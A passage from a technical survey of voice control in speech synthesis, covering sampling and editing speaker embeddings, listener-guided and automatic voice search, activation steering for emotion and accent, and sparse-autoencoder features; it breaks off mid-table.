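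A later comparison with human listeners was less favourable to TacoSpawn. For each sampled voice, *VoxGenesis* retrieved the three most similar training clips, and 20 people rated how likely it was that the sampled voice and the clips came from the same speaker, from 0 (unlikely) to 1 (very likely). A version of TacoSpawn scored 0.59, the paper's own systems scored 0.28 to 0.38, and real speech scored 0.22. TacoSpawn's voices also sounded more neutral, which may have made them easier to confuse with other people's, so the score doesn't prove that TacoSpawn copied speakers from its training data.

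Shi and Li (2023) instead counted distinct voices. They sampled 5,000 voices from their system, *VoiceLens*, and estimated that 2,858 of them were all at least as far from one another as neighbouring training speakers typically are. The training set had only 1,489 speakers, so the 2,858 could not all be copies of them. They also found that sampled voices from both VoiceLens and a version of TacoSpawn were somewhat closer together than training voices (0.22 against 0.26), so the near-perfect variety in Stanton and colleagues' results doesn't carry over to every data set.

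None of these tests compares the samples with people outside the training data, one of whom may recognise their own voice and object.

In most of Stanton and colleagues' listening tests, the sampled voices sounded about as natural as the synthetic training voices. With the audiobook model, listeners rated the naturalness of sampled voices at 3.54 out of 5 and training voices at 3.37. Sampled Australian voices scored lower than training voices, at 3.03 against 3.30, perhaps because the model was trained on far fewer Australians than Americans.

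### Sampling and editing by attribute

TacoSpawn in effect fits a separate mixture to the speakers with each combination of labels, and its training does not model the boundaries between these groups. This is a problem when groups overlap, as boys' and girls' voices do. Shi and Li sampled voices of Mandarin-speaking children with a requested gender and ran a gender classifier on the synthesised speech. The classifier's output matched the requested gender for 82.8% of TacoSpawn's samples, compared with 97.8% accuracy on recordings of real children.

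VoiceLens replaces the mixtures with a normalizing flow, a network f that converts an embedding e into another list of numbers z and can run backwards to recover e exactly. Since nothing gets lost, the probability of e follows from the probability of z:

log p(e) = log p(f(e)) + log |det J(e)|

J contains the derivatives of f, and the last term corrects for how much f stretches the space. If e is one number and f doubles it, the speakers spread over twice the length and their density halves, so the term adds log 2 to compensate.

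The designers choose a distribution for z, and training finds an f that produces it. In VoiceLens, z has 256 numbers: one for gender, one for age group, one for the level of background noise, and 253 for everything else about the voice. The gender number follows a bell curve centered on 0 for female voices and on 6 for male voices, each with a standard deviation of 1, so the two curves hardly overlap. If a speaker's label is missing, the training formula averages over its possible values.

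To sample a girl's voice, one draws the gender and age coordinates from the distributions for "female" and "child", draws the rest freely, and runs the flow backwards. To edit an existing voice, one converts it to z, changes one coordinate and converts it back.

An edit of this kind can follow a curve, which a fixed direction can't. Take a toy flow with two numbers:

z₁ = e₁ and z₂ = e₂ − e₁²

The voice embedding (1, 4) becomes z = (1, 3). Raising z₁ by one gives (2, 3), which converts back to the embedding (2, 7), a move of (1, 3). The embedding (3, 10) becomes z = (3, 1), and the same edit turns it into (4, 17), a move of (1, 7). The same change in z therefore moves the two embeddings in different directions.

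With VoiceLens, the classifier agreed with the requested gender for 92.7% of the children's voices. The improvement came from representing both genders in a single model, not from the flow alone. When Shi and Li trained a separate flow for each gender, agreement fell to 77.1%, which is worse than TacoSpawn.

They also tested editing on 199 training speakers with noisy voices. Raising the noise coordinate by 15 should have raised the signal-to-noise ratio by 15 decibels, and the average gain was 14.5. The edited voices stayed close to the originals by the automatic measure, with a median distance of 0.09, but listeners' ratings of speaker similarity fell by 0.54 points. Some of that drop may reflect the missing noise, as with Hsu and colleagues' cleaned-up clones.

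The labels cover only three of the 256 numbers, and Shi and Li acknowledge that the rest are hard to navigate because much of what makes a voice distinctive has no obvious name.

Written descriptions offer a wider vocabulary. Thebaud, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ProPS*, trained a network to turn a phrase such as "a young female speaker with an Indian accent" into a mixture over speaker embeddings. It starts from a bank of about 15,000 bell curves, 16 for each of 942 speaker profiles, and the description determines their weights. To check the samples, the team used classifiers trained on real embeddings:

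| Requested property | Classes | Correct on real embeddings | Correct on sampled embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 99.1% | 98.4% |
| Accent | 23 | 93.4% | 91.6% |
| Age | 4 | 59.8% | 65.4% |
| Pace | 5 | 37.4% | 31.6% |
| Pitch | 7 | 37.5% | 28.2% |
| Tone (monotone to animated) | 5 | 21.9% | 23.8% |

A better text encoder wouldn't fix the result for tone in the last row. The classifier did little better than chance at recognising tone even from real embeddings, so this space hardly represents tone in a usable form, and no choice of point can reliably produce a given tone. Thebaud and colleagues haven't yet turned the sampled embeddings into speech, so we don't know how the voices sound.

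### Voices between male and female

Some makers of voice assistants want a voice that listeners don't readily classify as male or female. The simplest approach is to average all speakers, but the result may happen to sound male or female. In *Generating Multilingual Gender-Ambiguous Text-to-Speech Voices*, the average of 1,196 speakers tended to sound male.

The team looked for better points between the male and female clusters, in the plane of the first two principal components. They estimated the density of male speakers, P_m, and of female speakers, P_f, at each point and combined them into a score:

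P_a = min(P_m, P_f)² / max(P_m, P_f)

If both groups have a density of 0.4 at a point, the score is 0.4. If one density is 0.8 and the other is 0.1, the score falls to 0.0125, because the point clearly belongs to one group. If both are 0.01, the score is 0.01, because few real speakers are nearby, and the synthesiser may do badly there. High scores form a ridge between the clusters, and the team took five points along it.

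Each point fixes two numbers, but an embedding has 256. The team filled in the rest either with the average of all speakers or by blending the nearest man and woman, which gave ten voices. In a listening test in five languages, 114 people gave over 15,000 ratings, and five of the ten voices sounded more ambiguous than the overall average did. The order of the voices from most male to most female barely changed with the listeners' gender or language.

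A good point on the ridge is not enough to make a voice sound gender-ambiguous, because the other components also carry some gender information. For example, two voices from the same point differed noticeably, and only one sounded ambiguous.

### Searching with listeners

Sampling suits people who will accept any voice of a certain kind. People with a particular voice in mind usually can't describe it precisely enough, but they can say which of two attempts is closer.

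van Rijn, Mertes and colleagues (2022), in *VoiceMe*, had groups of people find voices to suit faces. The team took pictures of 24 actors and made a cartoon and three painted versions of each, 120 images in all. A participant saw one of these faces, animated so that its lips moved with the speech, and a slider that changed one principal component of the speaker embedding. The task was to move the slider until the voice suited the face. Three people did this for the same component, and the program passed their average answer to the next three people, who adjusted another component. After ten components, the cycle began again.

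The procedure is called Gibbs Sampling with People, after Gibbs sampling, a statistical method for exploring a distribution over many variables by redrawing one variable at a time while holding the others fixed. Gibbs sampling normally calculates the probabilities for each draw, but nobody can calculate how well a voice suits a face, so this procedure uses people's choices instead.

In 48 hours, 180 participants completed 99 of the 120 searches, each with 22 steps. A separate group of 110 people then rated how well the voices matched the faces on a scale from 1 to 5. For the original photographs, the average rating rose from 2.7 for the random starting voices to 4.0 in the later steps. Ratings rose less for cartoons and least for paintings.

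Much of the improvement probably came from getting the gender right, since the voices for male and female faces quickly moved to typical male and female pitches. But voices for different versions of one face were also more alike than voices for different faces of the same sex, so participants must have responded to something else in the faces too. *Giving Robots a Voice* (2024) applies the same method to pictures of robots.

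A voice that suits a face isn't necessarily the person's own. In VoiceMe, the voices moved towards the actors' real ones for about ten steps and then mostly stopped getting closer. *Vclip* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the participants with a network trained to match faces and voices in online videos. The system samples 5,000 voices and keeps the ten that best match a face. When scored with a second network of the same kind, these voices matched the faces as well as the people's real voices did, but their average similarity to the real voices was only 0.25, compared with 0.13 for random voices and 0.59 for clones made from a recording. Shi and colleagues argue that a face doesn't contain enough information to reconstruct a voice.

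Recreating a patient's old voice has to rely on somebody's memory of it. *Personalized Voice Synthesis through Human-in-the-Loop Coordinate Descent* describes a search designed for this case. At each step, the user hears five versions of the voice that differ along one of 16 principal components and picks the one closest to the remembered voice. The differences between versions shrink after each pass through the components.

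Five participants searched for four target voices, with up to 32 choices per attempt. Six listeners then rated how similar the results were to the targets, from 0 to 100. The starting voices scored between 35 and 47. For three of the targets, most of the participants' final voices scored between 68 and 85. For the fourth, a speaker the researchers chose because simulated searches had done badly, the final voices scored between 53 and 75.

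These results are encouraging but probably overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the participants could listen to the target recording during the search. A patient or relative would have only a memory of the voice, which may be vague and may shift after hearing dozens of similar voices.

### Searching automatically

When a recording of the target exists, a program can evaluate the synthesised voice. In principle, it only has to change the voice vector slightly, synthesise a sentence, score the result, and keep the change if the score improves. It needs no information about how the synthesiser works. However, the score must rise only when the voice gets better, and speaker similarity alone can rise even when the voice hasn't improved.

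A speaker-verification network learns from recordings of people, so its scores are meaningful mainly for sounds that people make. A search tries many vectors, and some produce buzzing or distorted speech whose embedding happens to be close to the target's. The search keeps these vectors because the score doesn't penalize the distortion. Carbonneau and colleagues found that the score also hardly reflects speaking rate, so a search guided by it does little to match the target's rhythm.

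KVoiceWalk, an open-source program that searches for a target voice by randomly changing Kokoro's voice tables, combines three scores: similarity to the target, how alike two different sentences sound in the candidate voice, and how closely the speech's acoustic features match the target's. Suppose one candidate scores 0.93 for similarity but only 0.50 for consistency between sentences, while another scores 0.88 and 0.90. Ranking by similarity alone would put the first candidate ahead, even though its voice changes between sentences, while ranking by the average of the two scores puts the second ahead.

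Combining scores makes the search less likely to return a voice that scores well but sounds wrong to a person, though a long enough search may still find one that scores well on every measure.

The same loop can search over written instructions. In 2026, LAION's *13 Character Voices, Directed by Prompt* used it to find instructions that make LAION's voice-acting model sound like a goblin, a dragon or a grieving woman. Each generation tried about ten variants of the best instruction so far. The score combined how well a take matched the character's intended vocal qualities and emotions, how genuine the performance seemed, and how naturally growls or sobs blended into the speech. A further factor lowered the score of takes that a speech recogniser couldn't transcribe accurately.

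In the dragon's instruction, naming a place in the body ("a vast cavern of a chest") worked better than asking for enormous resonance. Adding more description often made the results worse. When the orc's instruction got a second phrase about its huge chest, the emotion score fell to 0.17, compared with 0.93 for the winning take.

Chance also had a large effect on the results. The same goblin instruction gave malice scores from 0.05 to 2.30 in different runs, so LAION generated 64 takes of each final instruction and kept the best. This makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the wording. No listeners took part in the scoring, and the automatic evaluations didn't always support the outcome. The winning ghost's instruction specified "no fullness", but the automatic caption described the voice as extremely full.

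### How much of a stranger fits in a style vector

Even a good search can only find voices that the synthesiser can produce. This may be the main limit on imitating a stranger's voice with a small model such as Kokoro, whose voices are style vectors of 256 numbers.

The best evidence comes from *kokoro-inno-clone-tuner*, an adapter released in 2026 that estimates a Kokoro voice from a short recording without changing Kokoro. According to its model card, average speaker similarity was 0.857 for the nearest of Kokoro's ready-made voices and about 0.92 after the first stage of fitting. That stage trained the adapter on speaker similarity alone, and the developer found that it missed the voices' texture and pitch. Adding measures of both to the training raised the similarity slightly, to 0.934.

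The nearest ready-made voice scores 0.857 on this scale even though it belongs to somebody else, so a similarity of 0.92 is weaker evidence of a near-perfect clone than it sounds. The adapter was also trained to raise this score. A stricter comparison on the adapter's package page, *Inno Clone Tuner*, uses 1,127 utterances from 39 speakers who weren't in the training data. It converts each similarity to a scale where 0 means a stranger and 1 means a second real recording of the same person.

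| Voice | Similarity | Converted score |
|---|---|---|
| Second real recording | 0.695 | 1.00 |
| F5-TTS | 0.650 | 0.94 |
| StyleTTS 2 | 0.386 | 0.46 |
| Kokoro, fitted by the adapter | 0.288 | 0.32 |
| Kokoro, nearest ready-made voice | 0.167 | 0.15 |

Fitting roughly doubles the converted score, but still only reaches about a third of the way from a stranger's voice to the target voice. The model card therefore describes the adapter as a tool for exploration, "not a strong identity cloner".

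This third is a lower bound on what Kokoro's space can hold. The adapter estimates the vector in one pass instead of searching for the best one, and its developer gave up some likeness to keep the audio clean. It also builds the prosody half of the vector mainly by blending ready-made voices, so it can't go far beyond their range of pitch and pace. A thorough search for each speaker might produce a closer likeness, but nobody seems to have measured how much closer under comparable conditions.

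The number of coordinates can't be the whole explanation, because StyleTTS 2 also uses 256 numbers and gets nearly halfway. Far fewer may be enough for some voices. *Personalized Voice Synthesis through Human-in-the-Loop Coordinate Descent* reduced speaker embeddings to 16 numbers and rebuilt the speech from them. For two speakers from the same collection as the training data, listeners rated the result's similarity to the original at about 86 out of 100. The rating was only 70 for a difficult speaker from another collection, probably because the training data contained few similar voices. This test was easier than cloning, since the pronunciation and timing came from the original recording.

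The range of voices a style space can represent therefore seems to depend more on the training voices than on the vector's length. If a synthesiser has never learned to produce a certain kind of rasp, no setting of its 256 numbers is likely to produce it. F5-TTS comes much closer to voices it wasn't trained on, partly because it uses the whole reference recording instead of a single vector, but it is also a larger model trained on far more speech.

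## Steering a model's internal activations

Sliders and searches change a vector that goes into the model, but many newer models have no such vector. Voxtral TTS, for example, takes the voice from a reference recording, and a ten-second clip fills 125 positions in its context. Adding one direction to such a recording can't make it angrier. Written instructions help only if the model has learned to follow them. Yang and Hansen (2026) point out in *Activation Steering for Accent-Neutralized Zero-Shot Text-To-Speech* that CosyVoice 3 accepts 26 fixed instructions, none of which removes a foreign accent from English.

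Activation steering adds a direction to the model's activations while it generates speech. Anyone with the weights can do this without retraining the model or editing the recording.

Many current models combine a language model that generates speech tokens with a flow-matching model that renders them, and one could steer either part. In CosyVoice 2, the language model has 24 layers, and the flow model has 56 layers that run ten times. F5-TTS has only a flow model, which converts text to a spectrogram in 32 steps.

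### Computing a direction and adding it

The usual method has four steps:

1. Run the model on many neutral recordings and many angry ones, and record the activation h at a chosen layer.
2. Average each group and subtract: v = mean(h | angry) − mean(h | neutral).
3. While the model generates new speech, add the direction at that layer: h′ = h + αv.
4. Restore the original length: h″ = h′ · ‖h‖ / ‖h′‖.

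As with style vectors, averaging doesn't remove differences that correlate with the labels, so researchers try to use the same speakers and sentences in both groups.

The fourth step keeps later layers from receiving activations of an unfamiliar size, but it can also shrink parts of the activation that v doesn't change. Suppose h = (3, 4), which has length 5, and v = (2, 0). With α = 1, the sum is (5, 4), and rescaling it to length 5 gives (3.90, 3.12). The second number has fallen from 4 to 3.12, although v is zero there. If that number helps to encode Ruth's timbre or the next word, the model now has less of that information. With α = 10, the result is (4.93, 0.86), which points almost entirely in the direction of the emotion vector v.

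### Steering the flow model

*EmoSteer-TTS* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2025) steers F5-TTS, the similar model E2-TTS, and the flow part of CosyVoice 2. It uses directions for six emotions, computed from 6,900 recordings in English and Chinese.

Their method adds a selection step. Speech unfolds over time, so each layer yields a sequence of difference vectors, one for each position, and some affect emotion more than others. The team synthesised speech using each position's vector alone, then used emotion2vec, a speech emotion recognition network, to estimate the probability of the target emotion. They kept the 200 positions with the highest probabilities and combined their vectors, giving more weight to those that scored higher.

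In F5-TTS, the paper steers five of the 22 layers (1, 6, 11, 16 and 21) at all 32 steps. Steering layers spread across the network worked much better than steering a block of neighbouring layers. The paper's code adds the vector only at the positions that hold the reference recording. In effect, this edits the model's internal representation of Ruth's calm clip, and the new speech takes on the edited emotion.

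The team tested the method on 100 neutral recordings with α = 2. For F5-TTS, the similarity between the output and real emotional speech, measured with emotion2vec embeddings, rose from 0.07 to 0.29. Word error rate rose from 2.14% to 2.79%, and speaker similarity fell from 0.66 to 0.64. For E2-TTS, word error rate rose from 2.71% to 3.28%, and speaker similarity fell further, from 0.64 to 0.59. CosyVoice 2 had a word error rate of 2.83% and a speaker similarity of 0.65 when steered, compared with 2.71% and 0.69 when given written emotion prompts.

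Since emotion2vec also helped choose the recordings and positions, its scores could overstate the gain. But F5-TTS's scores from a second network, SenseVoice, rose by nearly the same amount, from 0.04 to 0.26.

Xie and colleagues also removed emotion from a recording's influence, with

h′ = h − β(s · h)s

where s is the emotion's direction, scaled to length one. With β = 1, this removes exactly the part of the activation that lies along s. The experiments used β = 2.5, which reverses the part and makes it one and a half times as large. The method therefore pushes the speech past neutral, towards the opposite of the emotion, before the rescaling. For F5-TTS, similarity to neutral speech rose from 0.04 to 0.26.

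### Steering the language model

Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoEmo*, first tested whether the language model or the flow model in CosyVoice 2 produces the emotion. Both accept a reference recording, so the team could give one an emotional recording and the other a neutral one. They made a neutral version and four emotional versions of each sentence, then measured how closely the versions' loudness contours agreed, on a scale where 1 means identical. Average agreement was 0.31 when the language model received the emotional recording and 0.74 when the flow model did, so loudness differed much less between emotions in the second case.

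This suggests that loudness depends mostly on the language model. The result for pitch is less clear, with average agreements of 0.11 and 0.31. Both are far from 1, so pitch varied a good deal even when only the flow model received the emotion. The test also didn't measure timbre, so it could miss the sound of an angry speaker's tightened throat if the flow model adds it.

The team then used three collections, containing 20,691 recordings in total, in which actors perform the same sentences in different emotions. They computed directions from the recordings of half the speakers. To decide which layers to steer, they trained probes for emotion at every layer and tried steering each one. They chose layers 14 and 17 of CosyVoice 2's language model, and layers 1, 6 and 8 of IndexTTS2's. Within those layers, they changed the output of the attention step, in which each position gathers information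 from earlier ones.

Probe accuracy only moderately predicted where steering would work (the correlation was 0.51 in CosyVoice 2). In some early layers of IndexTTS2, probes could detect emotion well but steering had little effect. The team attributes this to the model's own emotion input continuing through later layers and overriding the change.

In CosyVoice 2, steering with α = 6 raised emotion2vec's average probability for the requested emotion from 0.02 to 0.37 for speakers who hadn't contributed to the directions. Word error rate rose from 4.31% to 5.33%, and speaker similarity hardly changed (0.899 before, 0.906 after). In IndexTTS2, the probability rose from 0.04 to 0.43, word error rate rose from 4.87% to 5.24%, and speaker similarity stayed at 0.92. IndexTTS2's built-in emotion setting reached a probability of only 0.23 on this test and reduced speaker similarity to 0.72.

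Ordinary instructions were more competitive on IEMOCAP, a collection of acted conversations that the team hadn't used to compute the directions. Telling CosyVoice 2 which emotion to use gave a probability of 0.58, and steering gave 0.59. The instructed speech was also more intelligible, with a word error rate of 2.5% against 6.9% for steering. Steering didn't raise the error rate, which was 7.4% with neither method.

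Steering is more clearly useful when the words contradict the emotion, as when somebody says "I'm fine" in a frustrated voice. For the IEMOCAP sentences with the strongest contradiction, the probability of the requested emotion was 0.20 without control, 0.44 with an instruction and 0.50 with steering. In IndexTTS2, steering did only slightly better than the built-in setting (0.68 against 0.67).

### Mixing emotions

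People often sound happy and sad at once, or surprised and a little angry. Wang, Tan and colleagues mix emotions with a weighted sum of their directions:

v_mix = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …, where the weights p sum to one

The emotions in the speech may not follow the proportions in the sum, because rescaling and the later layers are not linear.

To test this, the team used recordings about which human raters disagreed. If two of three raters heard happiness and one heard sadness, the weights were 2/3 and 1/3. The team steered the model with those weights, then ranked the emotions by how much emotion2vec's probability for each had risen. A rank correlation of 1 means that this ranking always matched the raters', and 0 means no relation. The table gives the results for CosyVoice 2, first on 772 recordings from CREMA-D, one of the three acted collections, and then on 1,055 from IEMOCAP.

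| Part steered | α | Rank correlation | Speaker similarity | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.87 / 0.89 | 1.1% / 6.7% |
| Flow model | 1.5 | 0.07 / 0.22 | 0.84 / 0.87 | 0.8% / 6.3% |
| Flow model | 2 | 0.19 / 0.12 | 0.81 / 0.84 | 0.8% / 6.2% |
| Language model | 5 | 0.21 / 0.22 | 0.87 / 0.89 | 0.8% / 6.3% |
| Both | 1.5 | 0.18 / 0.25 | 0.83 / 0.87 | 1.3% / 6.9% |
| Both | 2.5 | 0.14 / 0.08 | 0.77 / 0.80 | 6.5% / 20.9% |

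These correlations are low, so steering the language model got the order of the emotions only loosely right, though it did better than writing percentages into the instruction (0.10 on CREMA-D and 0.08 on IEMOCAP). The emotion meant to dominate rose the most in 72% of the CREMA-D clips. Very weak steering of the flow model reached 66% on the same measure with a rank correlation of about zero, so a method can score nearly that high without controlling the mixture.

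Xie and colleagues also found that giving two emotions equal weight doesn't produce them equally. When they added sadness and surprise at the same strength, emotion2vec assigned average probabilities of 0.28 to sadness and 0.42 to surprise. Steering can therefore blend emotions, but no experiment has shown that it can do so in chosen proportions.

The table gives stronger evidence about where to steer. Steering the language model left speaker similarity intact, while steering the flow model lowered it. In *A Geometric Perspective on Composable Emotion Steering in Text-to-Speech Models* (Wang, Bailey and Dang, 2026), three members of the CoCoEmo team used emotion probes to look for the reason. In the best language-model layer, a probe was 80% accurate for speakers in its training data and 71% for new ones. In the flow model, the figures were 89% and 62%. The flow model therefore represents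 anger differently for Ruth and for Daniel, and an average over other speakers may fit neither of them. The flow model also receives a speaker embedding, which the language model doesn't, so steering it can easily disturb the timbre.

They also estimated the number of independent directions in which the activations vary around each point. Pooling all the emotions raised this number by 0.84 on average in the language model and lowered it by 1.48 in the flow model. They interpret this as a sign that each emotion has its own directions in the language model, which would make emotions easier to combine. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on comparing two parts of a single system.

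Wang, Bailey and Dang conclude that steering the language model also gives better control of the proportions on both collections. On IEMOCAP, this depends on the strengths compared. They leave out α = 1.5, where steering the flow model matched steering the language model, and steering both did slightly better. The advantage in speaker similarity is better supported, so it is better to steer CosyVoice 2's language model if the speaker has to stay the same. This may not hold for every flow model, since F5-TTS lost only 0.02 in speaker similarity.

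Emotions are harder to mix if they share a direction. Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, computed emotion directions in Moshi, an open conversational model that listens and speaks at the same time. Kuli split ten speakers into two groups and compared the directions from each. The two anger directions had a cosine of 0.65, but anger from one group was nearly as close to surprise from the other, with a cosine of 0.60. After steering towards surprise, emotion2vec gave an average probability of 0.14 for surprise and 0.46 for happiness. Steering towards anger also produced more happiness than anger. Only steering towards sadness, whose direction was clearly different, worked as intended.

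Removing half of the shared part helped with anger, raising its probability from 0.18 to 0.29 and lowering that of happiness from 0.33 to 0.16, but it made surprise worse. Removing all of the shared part nearly eliminated the anger, so the shared part isn't just noise.

Such an overlap would limit how far changing the weights of a mixture can turn the combined direction. At one layer of Moshi, the directions for anger and happiness had a cosine of 0.69. If both directions have equal length, changing the mixture from equal parts to 70% anger and 30% happiness turns the combined direction by only about ten degrees. However, Kuli's results come from a compressed version of one model, which had a word error rate of 24% even before steering, and no listeners judged the speech.

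### Computed or trained directions

A mean difference requires no training. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *EmoShift*, train the change instead. Their method learns a matrix W for each emotion and computes

h′ = h + αε(hW)

where h is the final activation of CosyVoice's language model and ε is fixed at 0.001. The added part depends on h, so it differs from one speech token to the next, whereas a mean difference adds the same vector every time. Training adjusts only the matrices, which have 10 million parameters in total, so that the model predicts the tokens of real emotional speech more accurately. Training used 300 sentences from each of the ten English speakers in the Emotional Speech Database.

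| Version | Emotion recognised correctly | Word error rate | Speaker similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CosyVoice | 69.7% | 7.4% | 0.82 |
| All 311 million parameters retrained | 69.7% | 8.8% | 0.92 |
| EmoShift, α = 1 | 74.3% | 7.9% | 0.82 |
| EmoShift, α = 3 | 75.9% | 11.6% | 0.82 |

Ten listeners also rated EmoShift's emotional expression higher than the original model's, at 3.96 out of 5 against 3.67. The improvement is modest, but the original model already followed emotion prompts, so EmoShift had less to add than a method that starts from neutral speech. The test used new sentences by the same ten speakers as in training, so it doesn't show whether the trained matrices work for new speakers, as CoCoEmo's computed directions did.

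None of these studies compares trained and computed directions on the same model and test, so it isn't clear which is better, but there is good evidence against getting the direction by training a classifier. Vigneaux and Cole (2026), in *Steering intonational tunes in text-to-speech synthesis*, changed whether a sentence ended on a falling pitch, like a statement, or a rising one, like a question. They used CSM and Fish Audio S2, two models in which a large network passes its activations to a smaller one that produces most of the speech tokens. Adding a mean difference moved the final word's pitch about three quarters of the way to the other pattern. A classifier trained on the same activations could tell statements from questions, but adding its direction moved the pitch only 5% of the way in CSM and 14% in Fish Audio S2.

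A classifier can rely on any difference that identifies the right label, even one that barely affects the sound. EmoShift avoids this problem by training its matrices on speech generation. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech*, question the use of any single direction and change several learned features instead.

### Removing an accent

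Steering can also change properties other than emotion. If a Mandarin speaker supplies an English recording, Qwen3-TTS copies the accent along with the timbre. Yang and Hansen computed the average activation for Mandarin-accented speech minus the average for American speech, and subtracted this direction during generation:

h′ = h − αv

They restored the activation's length afterwards, as before. The direction came from 4,000 generated clips based on recordings of four Mandarin speakers and four Americans. They steered only one of the language model's 28 layers at a time, and layer 15 gave the best balance of accent and timbre.

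An accent classifier labelled 1.1% of clips from the larger version of Qwen3-TTS as American before steering and 88.7% afterwards. Word error rate fell from 3.4% to 2.2%, although the speech recogniser may simply be more accurate on American accents. Speaker similarity fell from 0.84 to 0.76. With the smaller version, the classifier labelled 97.3% of steered clips as American, but speaker similarity fell further, from 0.85 to 0.73.

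With only four speakers per accent, the direction could easily also contain differences between their voices. To reduce this, Yang and Hansen randomly altered the pitch, resonances and frequency balance of most of the reference recordings before computing the averages. The benefit was small. With 4,000 clips, the alterations raised speaker similarity from 0.75 to 0.76.

Some of the drop in similarity comes from the measure itself, since speaker embeddings also encode accent. When Yang and Hansen removed from the embeddings the directions that distinguish accents, the drop shrank by about a quarter. With one speaker-verification network, the share of steered clips accepted as the original speaker rose from 84% to 99%. Thirteen listeners gave the steered voices more than 4.1 out of 5 for similarity of timbre, slightly less than they gave the unsteered ones.

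The direction also worked less well on a more varied group of Mandarin speakers who hadn't contributed to it. The classifier labelled 49% of their steered clips as American, up from none. Word error rate fell from 56% to 32%, which is still too high for most uses.

The same kind of subtraction can steer a model away from one particular speaker's voice.

### When steering is too strong

Too large an α can make speech unintelligible or reduce emotion accuracy. In *EmoSteer-TTS*, α = 3 sometimes made the words unintelligible. EmoShift's emotion accuracy peaked at α = 3 and fell below that of the unsteered model at α = 4. Wang, Tan and colleagues found that values up to 4.5 were safe in their set-up and that values up to 6 occasionally damaged intelligibility. These values of α aren't comparable, because some methods scale the direction to length one and others don't, so a user has to find the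 limit for each model and direction.

The damage depends on what the direction changes. With α = 2, Yang and Hansen's accent direction drastically changed the speaker's identity. When they applied it to early layers, the model often failed to produce the end-of-speech token, so generation never finished. Vigneaux and Cole found that pushing too hard towards a rising pitch made the voice artificially high, and doing the same towards a falling pitch made it hoarse or breathy.

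This is partly because restoring the activation's length doesn't restore its direction, so a large α crowds out the information about words and speaker, as in the example with two numbers. Errors can also build up in a language model, since one badly distorted token affects those that follow.

Steering two parts of a model at once can degrade speech too much even when each change is tolerable alone. When Wang, Tan and colleagues steered both the language model and the flow model in CosyVoice 2 with α = 2.5, word error rate on IEMOCAP rose from 6.7% to 20.9%. The flow model's steering directions came from speech generated with an unsteered language model, so they may not suit the tokens that a steered one produces. This setting also had the highest average probability for the target emotions in that comparison, so anyone choosing α by emotion score alone would have picked it despite the errors.

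## Finding voice features with sparse autoencoders

Every steering direction described so far began with a named property, such as anger or a Mandarin accent, and a set of recordings that showed it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns thousands of directions from unlabelled activations, and people then work out what each one does. Researchers hope that each of these directions will change only one property, whereas a difference between averages can change several. Some directions may also correspond to properties that nobody thought to look for.

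### How a TopK autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is a "feature" with its own direction in the activation space. Diwan, Harwath and Choi (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Acoustic Features in Autoregressive Voice-Cloning TTS Models*, trained SAEs of a kind known as TopK, which compute

z = W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc

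f = ReLU(TopK(z))

x̂ = W_decᵀ f + b_dec

Here x is the activation, and z contains a score for every feature in the dictionary. TopK keeps the K highest scores and sets the others to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative scores to zero. The last line multiplies each active feature's direction by its score and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b to minimize the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² between x and its reconstruction x̂.

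Suppose an activation is (3, 5) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). With no offsets and K = 1, the scores are 3, 5 and 5.8. TopK keeps only the largest, so x̂ = 5.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.48, 4.64), and the squared error is 0.36. With only the first two directions, the best choice would be (0, 5), and the squared error would be 9. Training therefore tends to place directions where activations often lie. If whispered speech produces activations along one line, a feature for whispering reduces the error.

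Older SAEs encouraged sparsity by penalizing the sum of the scores, which also shrank the scores the network needed. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues replaced the penalty with TopK, which sets the number of active features directly. They also reduced the number of "dead" features, which stop activating and so stop learning. Up to 90% of features died without countermeasures, but only 7% did in their largest SAE, which had 16 million features. One countermeasure trains the dead features to reconstruct the leftover error, x − x̂. Diwan and colleagues also use this countermeasure. Their dictionary at layer 19 of Qwen3-TTS has 4,096 features for activations of 1,024 numbers, and at most 96 features are active at once.

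A small reconstruction error doesn't prove that an SAE's features are meaningful. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some common and some rare. Four types of SAE each explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, mostly common ones. On activations from real language models, SAEs with some parts fixed at random values scored nearly as well for interpretability as fully trained ones (0.87 against 0.90). Studies of SAE features therefore need a random baseline, which some speech studies lack.

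### Giving the features names

After training, each feature has a number and a direction but no label saying what it represents. Listening to examples of all 16,384 features would be tedious, so researchers use Gemini, a Google language model that accepts audio. They give it clips that strongly activate a feature, and it describes what the clips have in common.

*Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, published in June 2026, applied this method to the language model in CosyVoice3. That model processes text and speech tokens in one sequence, so the study first sorted features by whether they activated most strongly on text or speech. Gemini labelled the speech features from one-second clips centred on the moment of activation, with labels such as laughter, screaming with heavy breathing, and the consonant /k/. Text features usually responded to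 particular words. Feature 1376, for example, responds to "British" in written descriptions of a speaker's accent, so a label that mentions an accent doesn't necessarily describe a sound.

The study tested each label by having Gemini rate how well it matched unseen examples, some from the labelled feature and some from others. The score is the probability that an example from the labelled feature gets a higher rating than one from another feature, so random guessing would score 0.5. At layer 20, labels scored 0.921 for text features, 0.653 for speech features, and 0.558 for features that responded to both. A typical speech label is therefore only a rough guide. The scores may be too high because Gemini also wrote the labels.

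Diwan and colleagues tested each label in three ways. In the coherence test, Gemini is given eleven clips and picks out the one that doesn't activate the feature. In the label test, it identifies which of 20 unseen clips match the description. In the stability test, it writes new labels, partly from new clips, and these are compared with the original. To pass, a feature needs at least three correct answers in five coherence trials, 75% accuracy on the label test and reasonable agreement between labels. The team tested 500 features of each type at layer 19 of Qwen3-TTS.

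| Type of direction | Odd clip found | Label test accuracy | Features that passed all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
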